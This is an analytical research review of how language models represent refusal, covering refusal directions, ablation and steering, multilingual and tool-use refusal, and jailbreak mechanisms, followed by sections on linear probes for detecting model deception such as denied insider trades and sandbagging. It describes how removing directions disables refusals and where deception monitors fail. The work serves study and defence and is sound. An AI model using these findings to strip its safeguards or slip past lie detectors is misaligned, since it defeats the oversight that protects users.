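If two directions are perpendicular, removing one leaves the activation's position along the other unchanged at that layer, but later layers can still make the second depend on the first. Perpendicular directions therefore don't necessarily belong to independent mechanisms. Suppose an activation is (*a*, *b*) and the next layer adds *a* to *b* whenever *a* is positive. If the activation is (2, 1), the next layer raises *b* to 3. If a researcher first sets *a* to 0, *b* stays at 1.

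Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in real models. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, but removing either direction made the other weaker in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions *λ* and *μ* satisfy it if, at every layer,

cos(*x*, *λ*) = cos(*x* after removing *μ*, *λ*)

cos(*x*, *μ*) = cos(*x* after removing *λ*, *μ*)

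In other words, removing one direction must not change how strongly the other is present anywhere in the network. When the researchers penalized departures from these equations during the search, they still found several directions whose removal stopped clearly more refusals than removing a random one. Each new direction tended to be weaker than the ones before it. In Gemma 2 2B, their effects added up when the researchers removed several together. Changing the prompt could also weaken one of these directions, without any intervention inside the network.

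The researchers conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their criterion shows that the directions don't affect one another, but it doesn't rule out that they feed into the same later stage. In the small "or" network described earlier, *u* and *v* would pass the test in the early layer even though both feed the same later number *r*. The findings fit separate routes into a shared stage at least as well as they fit mechanisms that are separate throughout.

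The search was also biased toward similar results. Wollschläger and colleagues used the difference-in-means direction to generate the example replies, and every new direction had to reproduce those replies. They acknowledge that these shared targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

All of these directions came from refusals of harmful requests. Joad and colleagues' eleven categories include other grounds for refusal. Six concern safety or content policy, such as hate speech, crime and unqualified professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person with a body. Two more contain requests that are incomplete or have no definite answer, and the last contains harmless requests that sound dangerous. They computed each category's direction by subtracting the average activation on 32 harmless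 prompts from the average on 32 prompts in the category.

In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. The directions for hate speech and crime were almost the same (0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous were nearly perpendicular (−0.06). Random variation in the prompts can't explain the differences, since directions from separate samples of the same category had average cosines of 0.96 to 0.99. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities or information.

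The categories might also differ only because their prompts cover different topics. To check, the researchers sorted the prompts into 18 subject areas and found that every category covered many of them. They also rewrote prompts to change the reason for refusal while keeping the topic the same. After they turned safety prompts into requests beyond the model's abilities, steering along the resulting direction raised the number of replies citing a lack of ability from 6 to 26 out of 50. Four of the six kinds of rewriting shifted the stated reason as intended, though three did so only slightly. The other two did not. Topic therefore probably doesn't fully explain the differences between the categories.

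### What happened when they steered

Joad and colleagues steered each model on 200 prompts, half that called for a refusal and half that were harmless. Without steering, the model got half of each kind wrong. At the strength used for the main comparison, each of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92 percent of the prompts that called for a refusal and at least 93 percent of the harmless ones. The researchers compare this to a single knob that makes the model refuse more of everything.

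The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, because refusal rates can't differ much between directions once the model refuses nearly everything. At 30 percent of that strength, Gemma refused between 38 and 82 percent of the harmless prompts, depending on the direction. The safety directions generally took effect at lower strengths than the others. The direction for incomplete requests in Qwen-7B was a clear exception to the pattern, leaving the refusal rate at 50 percent, where it had started.

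The directions also changed the reason the model gave for refusing, so they are interchangeable for steering only if one ignores what the refusals say. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for requests that treat it as a person replied that it was an AI and could not act in the real world. When steered along the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand. In Gemma, all the refusals produced by the first direction cited a lack of ability, and 76 percent of those produced by the second cited an unclear request. The link between direction and reason was weaker in Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

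### What happened when they removed a direction

Removing a single safety direction had a less uniform effect. Joad and colleagues tested this on 47 prompts per category that Gemma normally refused. With the direction removed, Gemma refused none of the prompts about crime, hate speech or inappropriate topics, and at most 15 percent in any other safety category. It still refused 34 to 45 percent of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate or beyond its abilities.

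The researchers take the remaining refusals, which they put at roughly 0.3 to 0.5 across their three models, as a sign that non-safety refusals have additional components. But removing the safety direction also stopped more than half of Gemma's non-safety refusals, so these seem to depend partly on that direction. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the prompts were ones Gemma had refused, and the other two models may not have refused all of them even before the direction was removed.

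Another test used only prompts that each model normally refused. Removing a direction derived from safety prompts stopped 96 percent of Gemma's safety refusals and 25 percent of its other refusals. In Qwen-7B, the figures were 92 and 76 percent. Safety and non-safety refusals may therefore have more in common in some models than in others.

The researchers also removed each of the eleven directions in turn and report that removing most of them did little to stop refusals in other categories. In Gemma this is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because removing a direction never stopped more than 18 percent of the refusals in its own category, even though adding the same directions made the model refuse almost everything. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers estimated a direction. They estimated two safety directions from small samples of the same dataset, and removing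 one stopped 2 percent of Gemma's refusals while removing the other stopped 76 percent.

The evidence that one direction covers every kind of refusal is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary reports that a direction built from all eleven categories stopped 70 to 87 percent of refusals, and presents this as evidence for a shared component. In the detailed results, those figures belong to other directions, one of which was built from a single safety dataset. Directions built from even mixtures of the categories stopped only 27 to 46 percent on average.

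### A shared core of latents

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to see what the directions have in common. For each category, they ranked 16,384 latents by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. In each of three layers of Gemma, between 878 and 893 latents were in the top 1,000 for all eleven categories. They describe these latents as a reusable core of refusal features, supplemented by latents specific to certain kinds of refusal, such as one for requests to transcribe audio and another for anonymous threats.

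The overlap probably overstates how much the categories share. Few latents are active at once, so a list of 1,000 may include many that hardly distinguish refusals from answers. Comparing these lists with lists for an unrelated behavior would have shown how much of the overlap is specific to refusal, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

A shared latent may also have different roles in different categories. Given examples from all the categories, a language model labeled one latent as representing requests for harmful public messages. Given only requests beyond the abilities of the model being studied, it labeled the same latent as representing requests for an unsupported medium. The latent could represent something common to both, or respond to different things in different contexts.

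Steering gives better evidence that some of the latents matter. Adding the average direction of a category's ten top-ranked latents to the model's activations generally raised the refusal rate on both harmful and harmless prompts. Random sets of latents had much weaker effects.

### One control point, several contributors

Refusal can have several parts, as ablation suggests, and still have one control, as steering suggests. For example, suppose a model computes a number *s* for how unsafe a request is and a number *k* for how far the request exceeds the model's abilities, and refuses when *s* + *k* is at least 1.

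| Request | *s* | *k* | Normally | *s* removed | *k* removed | 1 added to *s* or *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement for mixing bleach and ammonia | 1.5 | 0.1 | refuses | answers | refuses | refuses |
| This afternoon's weather | 0.3 | 0.8 | refuses | answers | answers | refuses |
| A picture from a text-only model | 0.2 | 1.2 | refuses | refuses | answers | refuses |
| A soup recipe | 0 | 0.1 | answers | answers | answers | refuses |

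Adding 1 to either *s* or *k* has the same result for every request, so steering makes them look like the same control. Removing them one at a time shows that refusal has two contributors. Without *s*, the model stops refusing the unsafe request and one of the two requests it can't fulfill, much as Gemma did without its safety direction.

A single direction, (1, 1), also accounts for all the refusals in the example. Removing it always leaves two numbers that add up to 0. For the bleach advertisement, (1.5, 0.1) becomes (0.7, −0.7), and the score is 0. This direction is necessary and sufficient for every refusal in the table, even though *s* and *k* could come from unrelated computations. Arditi and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with several mechanisms, as long as they feed into a common score.

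Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found such a shared path in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They made three steering vectors for refusal, one by averaging and two by training, and traced each vector's circuit, the set of connections through which it affected the model's replies. The cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90 percent or more. Each circuit also worked when the researchers steered with either of the other vectors. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

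Part of the explanation may be that most entries in such a vector don't matter. Cheng and colleagues set 85 to 96 percent of them to zero and kept most of the effect, and the vectors from the three methods shared some of the important entries. But all three vectors targeted refusals of harmful requests, and the researchers added them at the same layer. They also traced how steering causes or prevents refusal, and the model may refuse differently without steering.

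Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one model to put verbs into the past tense and another to translate English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the change that normally occurs in the activation when the model does the task. At the natural size, they had little effect. The study didn't look at refusal, but strong steering toward refusal could likewise push a model into a state it never reaches otherwise.

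If adding a direction makes a model refuse, some path leads from that direction to refusal, though the model may never use that path on its own. If two directions have the same effect, their paths may merge, or both may be strong enough to overwhelm whatever else the model computes. Removing a direction is a better test of what the model uses. As with any ablation, though, other mechanisms may also have contributed if the model stops refusing, and a backup may have taken over if it still refuses.

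### Where one direction is not enough

The single-direction result holds up best for ordinary refusals of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests seem to be spread over more directions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that it takes more dimensions to capture 80 percent of the variation in activations on wrongly refused requests than on harmful ones. This could be because the wrongly refused requests are more varied, not because the model refuses them in more varied ways. *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, refusal also depends partly on the written reasoning, and not only on a direction in the activations.

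Wang and colleagues also studied refusals that have nothing to do with safety. They gave Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B harmless questions along with an instruction to refuse every request. Removing directions derived from harmful requests did little to stop these refusals. The researchers then looked for directions specific to refusing on instruction, but even five at once didn't give reliable control. Removing them had little effect on Llama and made many of Qwen's replies incoherent.

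The researchers may have failed to find such directions partly because of how they looked for them. They derived the safety directions from prompts alone, but derived the others from prompts followed by complete replies, using the activation at the last token. By then the model has already refused, so the activation may reflect how a refusal ends more than what caused it. This doesn't explain why the safety directions had so little effect when the model refused because it was told to.

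## Do refusals on different grounds and in different settings use the same computation?

The usual way of finding a refusal direction doesn't separate the harmfulness of a request from the decision to refuse it. If the model represents these separately, two refusals could share one and differ in the other.

### Recognizing harm and refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused, then checked which other requests had similar activations. Activations at the last token of the user's request grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model answered was still close to other harmful requests. Activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, grouped by whether the model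 was about to refuse.

The directions from these two tokens were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1, yet adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To test whether the two directions work differently, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harm direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The harm direction therefore does more than promote the words of a refusal, since here it promoted a word of agreement.

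The test is less informative about the refusal direction. When the request was to make a bomb, adding that direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No". The direction seems to promote negative words whatever the question, so it could also have changed the model's judgment of the cake without any sign in the reply. When a reader objected that "No" is an answer and not a refusal, Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by promoting words associated with refusing.

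*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports mixed results from a similar test. Adding a harm direction flipped 33 percent of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, it flipped 23 percent at first, but none in a repeat that matched the size of the added vectors and included a random direction as a control.

Zhao and colleagues also found that harm directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. We would expect this if a model recognizes different dangers in different ways and then passes the results to a common later stage.

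### Refusing in different languages

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) looked for the same separation in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a harm direction for English and for each of five Indian languages. In a middle layer, the cosine similarity was about 0.90 between the English direction and the others, and about 0.95 among the Indian languages. A probe in the same layer identified the language of a prompt only 40 percent of the time, where guessing would give 17 percent. Probe accuracy was 99.6 percent near the start of the network and 96 percent at the end.

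The researchers then compared the model's activations when it refused with those when it complied. The difference was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. It was about 37 times as large in the last layer as in an early one.

The two directions are perpendicular, but they appear to be part of the same causal chain. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction in a middle layer at every step of the model's writing, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, but only 4 percent of harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same length produced refusals in about 13 percent of cases. When they added the harm direction in only a single pass through the network, its effect disappeared before the last layer. The refusal seems to build up as the model writes, which may be peculiar to models that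 reason in writing. The second model they examined doesn't reason in writing, so they could not use it to test this idea.

Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model: most of its layers contain many small networks called experts, and each token is sent to only a few of them. For each language, the researchers listed the ten experts in a layer whose use was most closely related to harmfulness. The average Jaccard overlap between the English list and the others was 0.43 in the middle layer. In the last layer it was 0.03, about what chance would give. They suggest that the languages share the recognition of harm but turn it into a refusal through different experts. Alternatively, there may be no expert in the last layer that tracks harm closely. The top ten would then be mostly noise, and the lists would differ anyway. Ablating the experts on one language's list and testing refusals in another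 would help distinguish these explanations.

Other evidence suggests that languages share more than the recognition of harm. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), removing a refusal direction derived from English, German, Chinese or Thai stopped nearly all refusals in almost every language tested. But models already refuse reliably in these languages.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to three languages with less training data. Without any intervention, Qwen2.5-14B complied with 5 percent of harmful requests in English, 25 percent in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Since compliance in the last two could hardly rise, Ivanova calculated the share of the remaining refusals that an ablation stopped:

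Δ = (*c*_after − *c*_before) / (1 − *c*_before)

Here *c* is the compliance rate, so a rise from 92 to 96 percent gives a Δ of 0.5. Removing the English direction stopped more than half of the remaining refusals in each language. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction had almost no effect on refusals in either of those languages, and removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more. Removing the Tajik direction did raise compliance in Belarusian from 25 to 72 percent, so Ivanova's conclusion that neither direction works reliably on any language goes somewhat too far.

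The failed transfers are poor evidence for a separate refusal mechanism in Bashkir or Tajik, because a direction derived from requests that the model mostly answers can't contain much of whatever causes refusal. The few refusals in these languages mostly depended on the English direction, which suggests that they share a mechanism with English but that harmful requests in Bashkir and Tajik seldom activate it.

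*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) studied 18 languages and three models and found two ways this can happen. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, probes could still recognize harmful requests (AUROC of at least 0.85), but the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak to produce a refusal. In some of the languages with the least data, probes in late layers did little better than chance, so the model may not have recognized the harm at all. Kompella and Mahajan's conclusion that detection is intact therefore probably holds for the languages they studied but not for every language.

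### Ignorance and safety

All the refusals so far were responses to harmful requests. Son and colleagues compared safety refusals with refusals out of ignorance, keeping topic and wording nearly constant. They wrote prompts in sets of four. A set might ask how to find a phone number, with one prompt about a person who doesn't exist and another about a real person whose number is private. Each of these two prompts has a control with almost the same wording, but about a number that the model can properly help with.

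The researchers started with 600 pairs of refusal prompts and kept the 213 sets for which all six models refused both prompts in the pair and answered the controls. The models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, each in its original version and in a version the researchers had trained further to refuse on both grounds. This filtering makes the comparison clean but leaves out borderline requests, on which the two kinds of refusal might work differently.

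For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the activation on the control from the activation on the refused prompt and averaged the differences over all the sets to get what they call a shift. The cosine between the ignorance shift and the safety shift peaked at 0.70 to 0.79, a quarter to half of the way through the network.

They also divided each shift, scaled to length 1, into a part along the line halfway between the two and a part perpendicular to it. The lengths were 0.92 to 0.95 and 0.32 to 0.39, which they present as evidence that the common part dominates. But these numbers follow from the cosine. If two vectors of length 1 have cosine *c*, the parts always have lengths

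√((1 + *c*) / 2) and √((1 − *c*) / 2)

and a cosine of 0.70 gives 0.92 and 0.39.

The common part could represent a decision to refuse, or it could represent the unusual or sensitive subject matter that sets each refused prompt apart from its ordinary control. The steering results favor the first interpretation, since adding either shift generally made the models refuse more of the control prompts. The effect was large in the retrained Llama, moderate in Qwen and smaller in Gemma. But steering doesn't show how much the models normally depend on either shift.

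Probes trained on safety refusals distinguished ignorance refusals from their controls with 80 to 86 percent accuracy, but probes trained on ignorance refusals reached only 58 to 63 percent on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusals depend more on the shared component. Another explanation is that the ignorance probes learned an easy cue, the invented names. This would fit their higher accuracy on their own kind of refusal, about 95 percent compared with 82 to 86 percent for the safety probes. As in the small "or" network, the task is underspecified, so a probe that can succeed by detecting unfamiliar names need not use a shared signal, even if the model relies on that signal equally for both kinds of refusal.

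### Does the model commit first and find its reasons later?

Son and colleagues propose that refusals share an initial commitment to refuse and take on their specific grounds later, which they call "commit-then-specify". To find the layers where the grounds appear, they took the part of the final-layer ignorance shift that safety refusals don't share, and measured how far the ignorance and safety shifts extended along it in each layer. Both stayed near zero through most of the network, then moved apart in the last few layers. Son and colleagues also translated the final-layer directions of the retrained Llama into words. The shared direction promoted "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two shifts separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

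This is fairly good evidence about when the model prepares its explanation, but it doesn't show that the model determines the grounds only after committing to refuse. A network can represent the same property along different directions in different layers, so a direction from the final layer may miss an earlier version of the signal. The researchers repeated the measurement with directions from other layers and still found the divergence mostly late. However, they measured it using the full length of each shift, and such differences can grow greatly through a network, as they did in Sarvam-30B, so a small early divergence would be hard to see.

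Their probes suggest that there is one. The gap between the two directions of transfer was already present in early layers, and probes trained to tell ignorance refusals from safety refusals beat chance in every layer. This is unsurprising, because a model has to detect something about a request before it can refuse it, and recognizing an invented person is different from recognizing a private phone number. So the processing for the two grounds is probably separate at the start, partly merges in the middle, and separates again as the model generates the wording.

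Removing the shared direction would be a better test than adding it. If the model commits to refusing through a shared process, removing that direction should stop both kinds of refusal. Removing only the late, ground-specific part should leave the refusals in place but change the stated reasons. Son and colleagues ablated ten attention heads that contributed to the ignorance-specific signal. This weakened the signal much more than ablating random heads did, but they didn't measure the effect on the model's replies. They acknowledge that the perpendicular part of a shift need not be a separate causal mechanism.

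The answer may vary between models. In Joad and colleagues' removal experiments, other refusals depended on a safety direction much more in Qwen than in Gemma. Yet Son and colleagues' cosine similarities for the same two model families were close, at 0.79 and 0.71. The two studies used different prompts, but two kinds of refusal can evidently have about the same cosine similarity in two models and still depend on each other to very different degrees.

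### Chatting and using tools

A model connected to tools can send an email or change a file instead of describing how to do it. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and with tools they were instructed to use. Every model refused less often with tools. The drop ranged from 15.5 percentage points in Gemma-4-12B to 84.4 in Llama-3.1-8B, which refused 94 percent of the requests in conversation and 10 percent with tools.

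The researchers also tested intermediate steps. Agent instructions made little difference without tools. Showing the model the tools but telling it to reply in ordinary prose produced 35 to 88 percent of the full drop, or 23 to 62 percent when the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to call a tool. The scoring could explain part of the gap, because another language model judged the conversational replies while a program checked for the relevant tool calls.

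One possible explanation is that models fail to recognize harm when it appears in a request for action. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harm direction in each setting and used it to separate harmful from harmless requests in the other. The conversational direction separated tool requests with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, and the tool direction did about as well on conversations (0.73 to 0.94).

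They took these measurements just before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations reflect refusal more than harm. The "harm" direction may therefore capture a good deal of refusal, especially in conversation, where the models refused nearly every harmful request. But refusal can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-8B refused only a tenth of the harmful requests when it had tools, yet its conversational direction still reached 0.81. Most of the harmful requests it was about to carry out must have produced different activations from harmless ones.

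The models seem instead to require a stronger harm signal before they refuse when they have tools. Suppose a model refuses when its harm score exceeds 0.2 in conversation and 0.6 with tools. It would refuse a request that scores 0.4 only in conversation, but would refuse one that scores 0.8 in both settings. The data roughly fit this pattern. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 points higher in conversation, and the gap was smaller for requests with high scores. The comparison assumes that a given score means the same thing in both settings. Tools also moved activations along the harm direction, though no more than along random directions, so some of the apparent change in threshold could be a change in the scale.

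Other measurements suggest that the computation changes between the two settings, as well as the threshold. A change in threshold alone would be compatible with one shared mechanism. In late layers, the harm directions from the two settings had cosines of only 0.22 to 0.71, while directions estimated from separate halves of the data within a setting had cosines of 0.94 or more. The researchers also calculated how much each neuron in four late layers contributed to the harm signal. In all but one model, these contributions had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 between halves of the data, but only 0.11 to 0.45 between settings.

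They then ablated the neurons that contributed much more in one setting than in the other. In seven of the eight models, ablating a setting's own neurons weakened its harm signal more than ablating the other setting's neurons. This pattern did not hold in the eighth, GPT-OSS-20B, the only one that uses a mixture of experts. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent result.

This ablation is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers chose the neurons because they contributed more to the harm signal in one setting, so removing them predictably weakened the signal there. They tested on requests they had not used for the selection, which rules out an effect limited to the selection sample, but they measured the harm signal and not whether the model refused. The results support the view that partly different computations produce the harm signal in the two settings, but they don't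 show whether ablating the neurons for one setting would stop refusals there without affecting refusals in the other.

### Between models

A finding about refusal in one model may not hold in another. Reblitz-Richardson compared what refusal depends on in four models, using pairs of similar requests, one morally acceptable and one not. Copying activations from one request's run into the other's changes the model's signals for both refusal and moral disapproval. The comparison measures how much of each change remains when one copies only the part of the activation that lies along certain directions.

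In OLMo-3-7B, copying 16 directions related to morality reproduced 66 percent of the change in moral judgment but only 24 percent of the change in refusal. Copying a single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the change in refusal, so the wider range of moral content added nothing. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral content reproduced 79 percent of the change in judgment and 85 percent of the change in refusal, compared with 59 percent for harm alone. Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on whether a request looks harmful, while refusal in Llama also depends on other things that make it wrong.

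The decision to refuse also seems to become fixed at different points in different models. In Llama, shifting a request's activations toward harmlessness lowered the refusal signal in earlier layers but no longer did so reliably by layer 16. In OLMo and Qwen2.5-7B, the same shift still lowered the signal at the corresponding stage. In GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons in writing, the decision could change even later. When Reblitz-Richardson altered its written reasoning, the model refused all 7 harmless requests in one test and complied with 6 of 10 requests it had previously refused.

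| Model | What refusal depends on | When the model commits |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | Harm, with little other moral content | Late |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Broad moral content | Early |
| Qwen2.5-7B | More than harm alone, but how much more is unclear | Late |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Mainly harm (correlation only) | Reversible during its reasoning |

The evidence for these differences is uneven. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs of requests, and the uncertainty range for the gap between judgment and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refused only about 17 percent of the most severe requests in one test, so the experiment mostly measured changes in an internal signal rather than actual refusals. The contrast with Llama has some independent support. Removing Llama's refusal direction lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 75 to 60 percent, while doing the same in OLMo lowered it only from 75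 to 73 percent.

Since the four models differ in design, size and training, it is hard to know what causes these differences. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, show that chance plays a part. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. They took 75 small models, three for each of 25 collections of training text, and gave two copies of each model the same safety training. They compared how often each of 3,212 jailbreaks succeeded. Two copies that shared their initial training were vulnerable to nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models trained separately on the same text, hardly more than the 0.779 for models trained on different text. The study measured only behavior, so the models could have different refusal mechanisms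 or similar ones with different weak points.

### Do jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether jailbreaks defeat refusal in the same way. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes on five models to predict which jailbreak attempts would succeed. The probes were at least 70 percent accurate on the kinds of attack they had been trained on, but on a new kind their average accuracy was typically below 70 percent and often below chance. A Mistral model was an exception. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) subtracted a request's activation without a jailbreak from its activation with one, and averaged the results to get a vector for each kind of attack. When they subtracted one kind's vector from activations on successful attacks of all kinds, at most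 14 percent on average still succeeded, compared with 57 to 71 percent when they subtracted a random vector.

The results are compatible because the methods test different things. Ball and colleagues' vectors partly reverse the difference between a disguised request and a plain one. Because the models refuse plain requests, this could restore refusal however an attack had weakened it. Kirch and colleagues' probes had to predict which disguised requests would succeed, and a probe can do this for familiar attacks by using cues that other attacks lack. So neither the probes' failure to transfer nor the vectors' success shows whether the attacks share a mechanism.

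Newer work suggests that refusal can fail in at least two ways. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied attacks that embed a request in a fictional role. In three families of models, the internal difference between harmful and harmless requests stayed strong at the request but weakened where the answer begins. Reversing selected internal changes there restored refusal, so the weakening at least partly caused the failure. Other attacks seem to interfere earlier. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the harm direction or the refusal direction before the model starts to reply, and that classes of attack differ in which combination of the two signals remains. An attack that hides the harm and one that keeps recognized harm from triggering refusal would both leave the refusal signal too weak. Strengthening that signal could therefore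 counter either attack, even though a probe trained on the first might not recognize the second.

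## Is deception one thing inside a language model?

People can usually recognize a refusal by reading it, but a deceptive answer may look just like an honest one, so researchers need another way to label deception. They have chosen different criteria. Some count an answer as deceptive if it is false, others only if the model has also shown that it can give the correct answer, and others if the prompt instructed the model to mislead someone or gave it an incentive to. When a probe trained on one kind of deception fails to detect another, the model may be producing the two through different mechanisms, or the labels may describe different behaviors.

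### False, believed false, or meant to mislead

Suppose a model that manages a stock portfolio trades on an insider tip and then tells its manager that it didn't. The denial is false, the model's own transcript shows that it is false, and the model may be denying the trade in order to mislead. Other answers have only some of these properties:

| Answer | False | Believed false | Meant to mislead |
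|---|---|---|---|
| Denies a trade it made | yes | yes | probably |
| Repeats a wrong date from its training texts | yes | no | no |
| Writes a liar's lines for a play | yes | yes | no |
| Gives other true reasons for the trade and omits the tip | no | no | yes |

Falsity is the easiest of these to label, but it doesn't separate lies from mistakes. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) looks for statements that the model believes to be false, and leaves intent aside. It accepts three kinds of evidence about belief: the fact appears in the model's context, such as in a tool's output; the model gives a different answer once researchers remove a pressure to lie; or the model learned the fact in training. Anyone reading the transcript can spot the lie in the first case, but the transcript may not be enough in the other two, since two models can deny a hidden goal in the same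 words when only one of them has it.

Researchers can easily misjudge what a model believes. To test lie detectors, they often train models to lie, but a model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it, or may only have learned to repeat the sentence. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Other researchers had trained one of the models to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing it, yet in unrelated tasks it still assumed a male user 23 percent of the time. Cooney and colleagues also checked a benchmark in which models give wrong answers to hazardous questions, supposedly to avoid helping with harm. The language model they used as a checker disagreed with the benchmark's answer key for 34 percent of the supposed lies.

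Intent is even harder to establish. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say that it did. A quarter of the time it trades and denies it, but it doesn't choose the denial for its effect on anyone. For a language model, Shkolnikov proposes comparing a false denial of a trade, which protects the profit, with a false confession to one, which gains nothing. If the model favors only the false denial, the advantage of misleading someone probably contributes to its choice. Studies of probes rarely include such a test, and when they refer to intent, they usually mean that the prompt contained an instruction or incentive to deceive.

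### The instruction-pair probe

Much of the recent work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to make one:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth."
2. Insert it as the model's reply under two prompts, one telling the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and one telling it to pretend to be a dishonest person.
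3. Record the activations at one layer for the tokens of the reply, but leave out the end of the statement. At "The blue whale is the", the reply could still turn out true or false.
4. Train a linear probe to predict which of the two prompts came before the reply.

To use the probe on a new answer, one averages its score over the answer's tokens and compares the average with a threshold, typically set so that 1 percent of harmless answers exceed it. (Descriptions of the method differ on exactly which tokens the probe reads in training.)

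The two members of a pair contain the same reply and differ only in the instruction, so the probe can't use the reply's truth to tell them apart. It may therefore learn to detect either an intention to deceive or the model playing a dishonest character. Natarajan and colleagues found that the probe flagged many harmless answers where the model was writing fiction, which suggests that it partly detects role-play.

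In the original results, the AUROC was 0.96 or higher on scenarios such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance, and the probe reportedly caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using scores for individual tokens, although the probe classifies an answer by its average score. With the threshold corrected, the catch rate on the role-playing scenarios fell from 96 to 73 percent. The correction doesn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

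### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues trained probes on each of five kinds of text: statements that are true or false by definition, as facts about the world, by logic, or within a work of fiction, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behavior. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes for each kind had AUROCs above 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

They failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains sycophantic lies, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. The researchers asked science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with the user's preferred answer and a made-up biography, such as that of a mathematician with a PhD. They counted it as a lie if the model switched from its original answer to the user's. In the other dataset, which they call expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model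 to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects falsehoods. The researchers label true statements in this dataset as lies because they violate that expectation.

The expectation-inverted dataset is poor evidence for separate mechanisms because it reverses the usual labels. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth. Reversing the probe's output would give 0.72, so the probe had learned something about literal truth, but with the opposite sign.

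A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each. It can't have measured literal truth alone, since true statements count as honest in most of the datasets but as lies in the inverted one. Adding a signal for the dishonest instruction wouldn't help, because it would shift all the scores in the inverted dataset equally. The probe must have used a signal that depends on the combination of a statement's truth and the instruction. This could be a signal for whether the statement is what the user asked for, or a separate truth signal that is active only when the model is playing a dishonest character. The result shows that there is a general direction for detecting lies, but it doesn't show that the model has a single notion of lying.

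The Mahalanobis cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56 percent for the plain cosine. Earlier studies reported nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks and concluded that models represent truth in several distinct ways. If those studies relied on the plain cosine, they probably overstated the differences.

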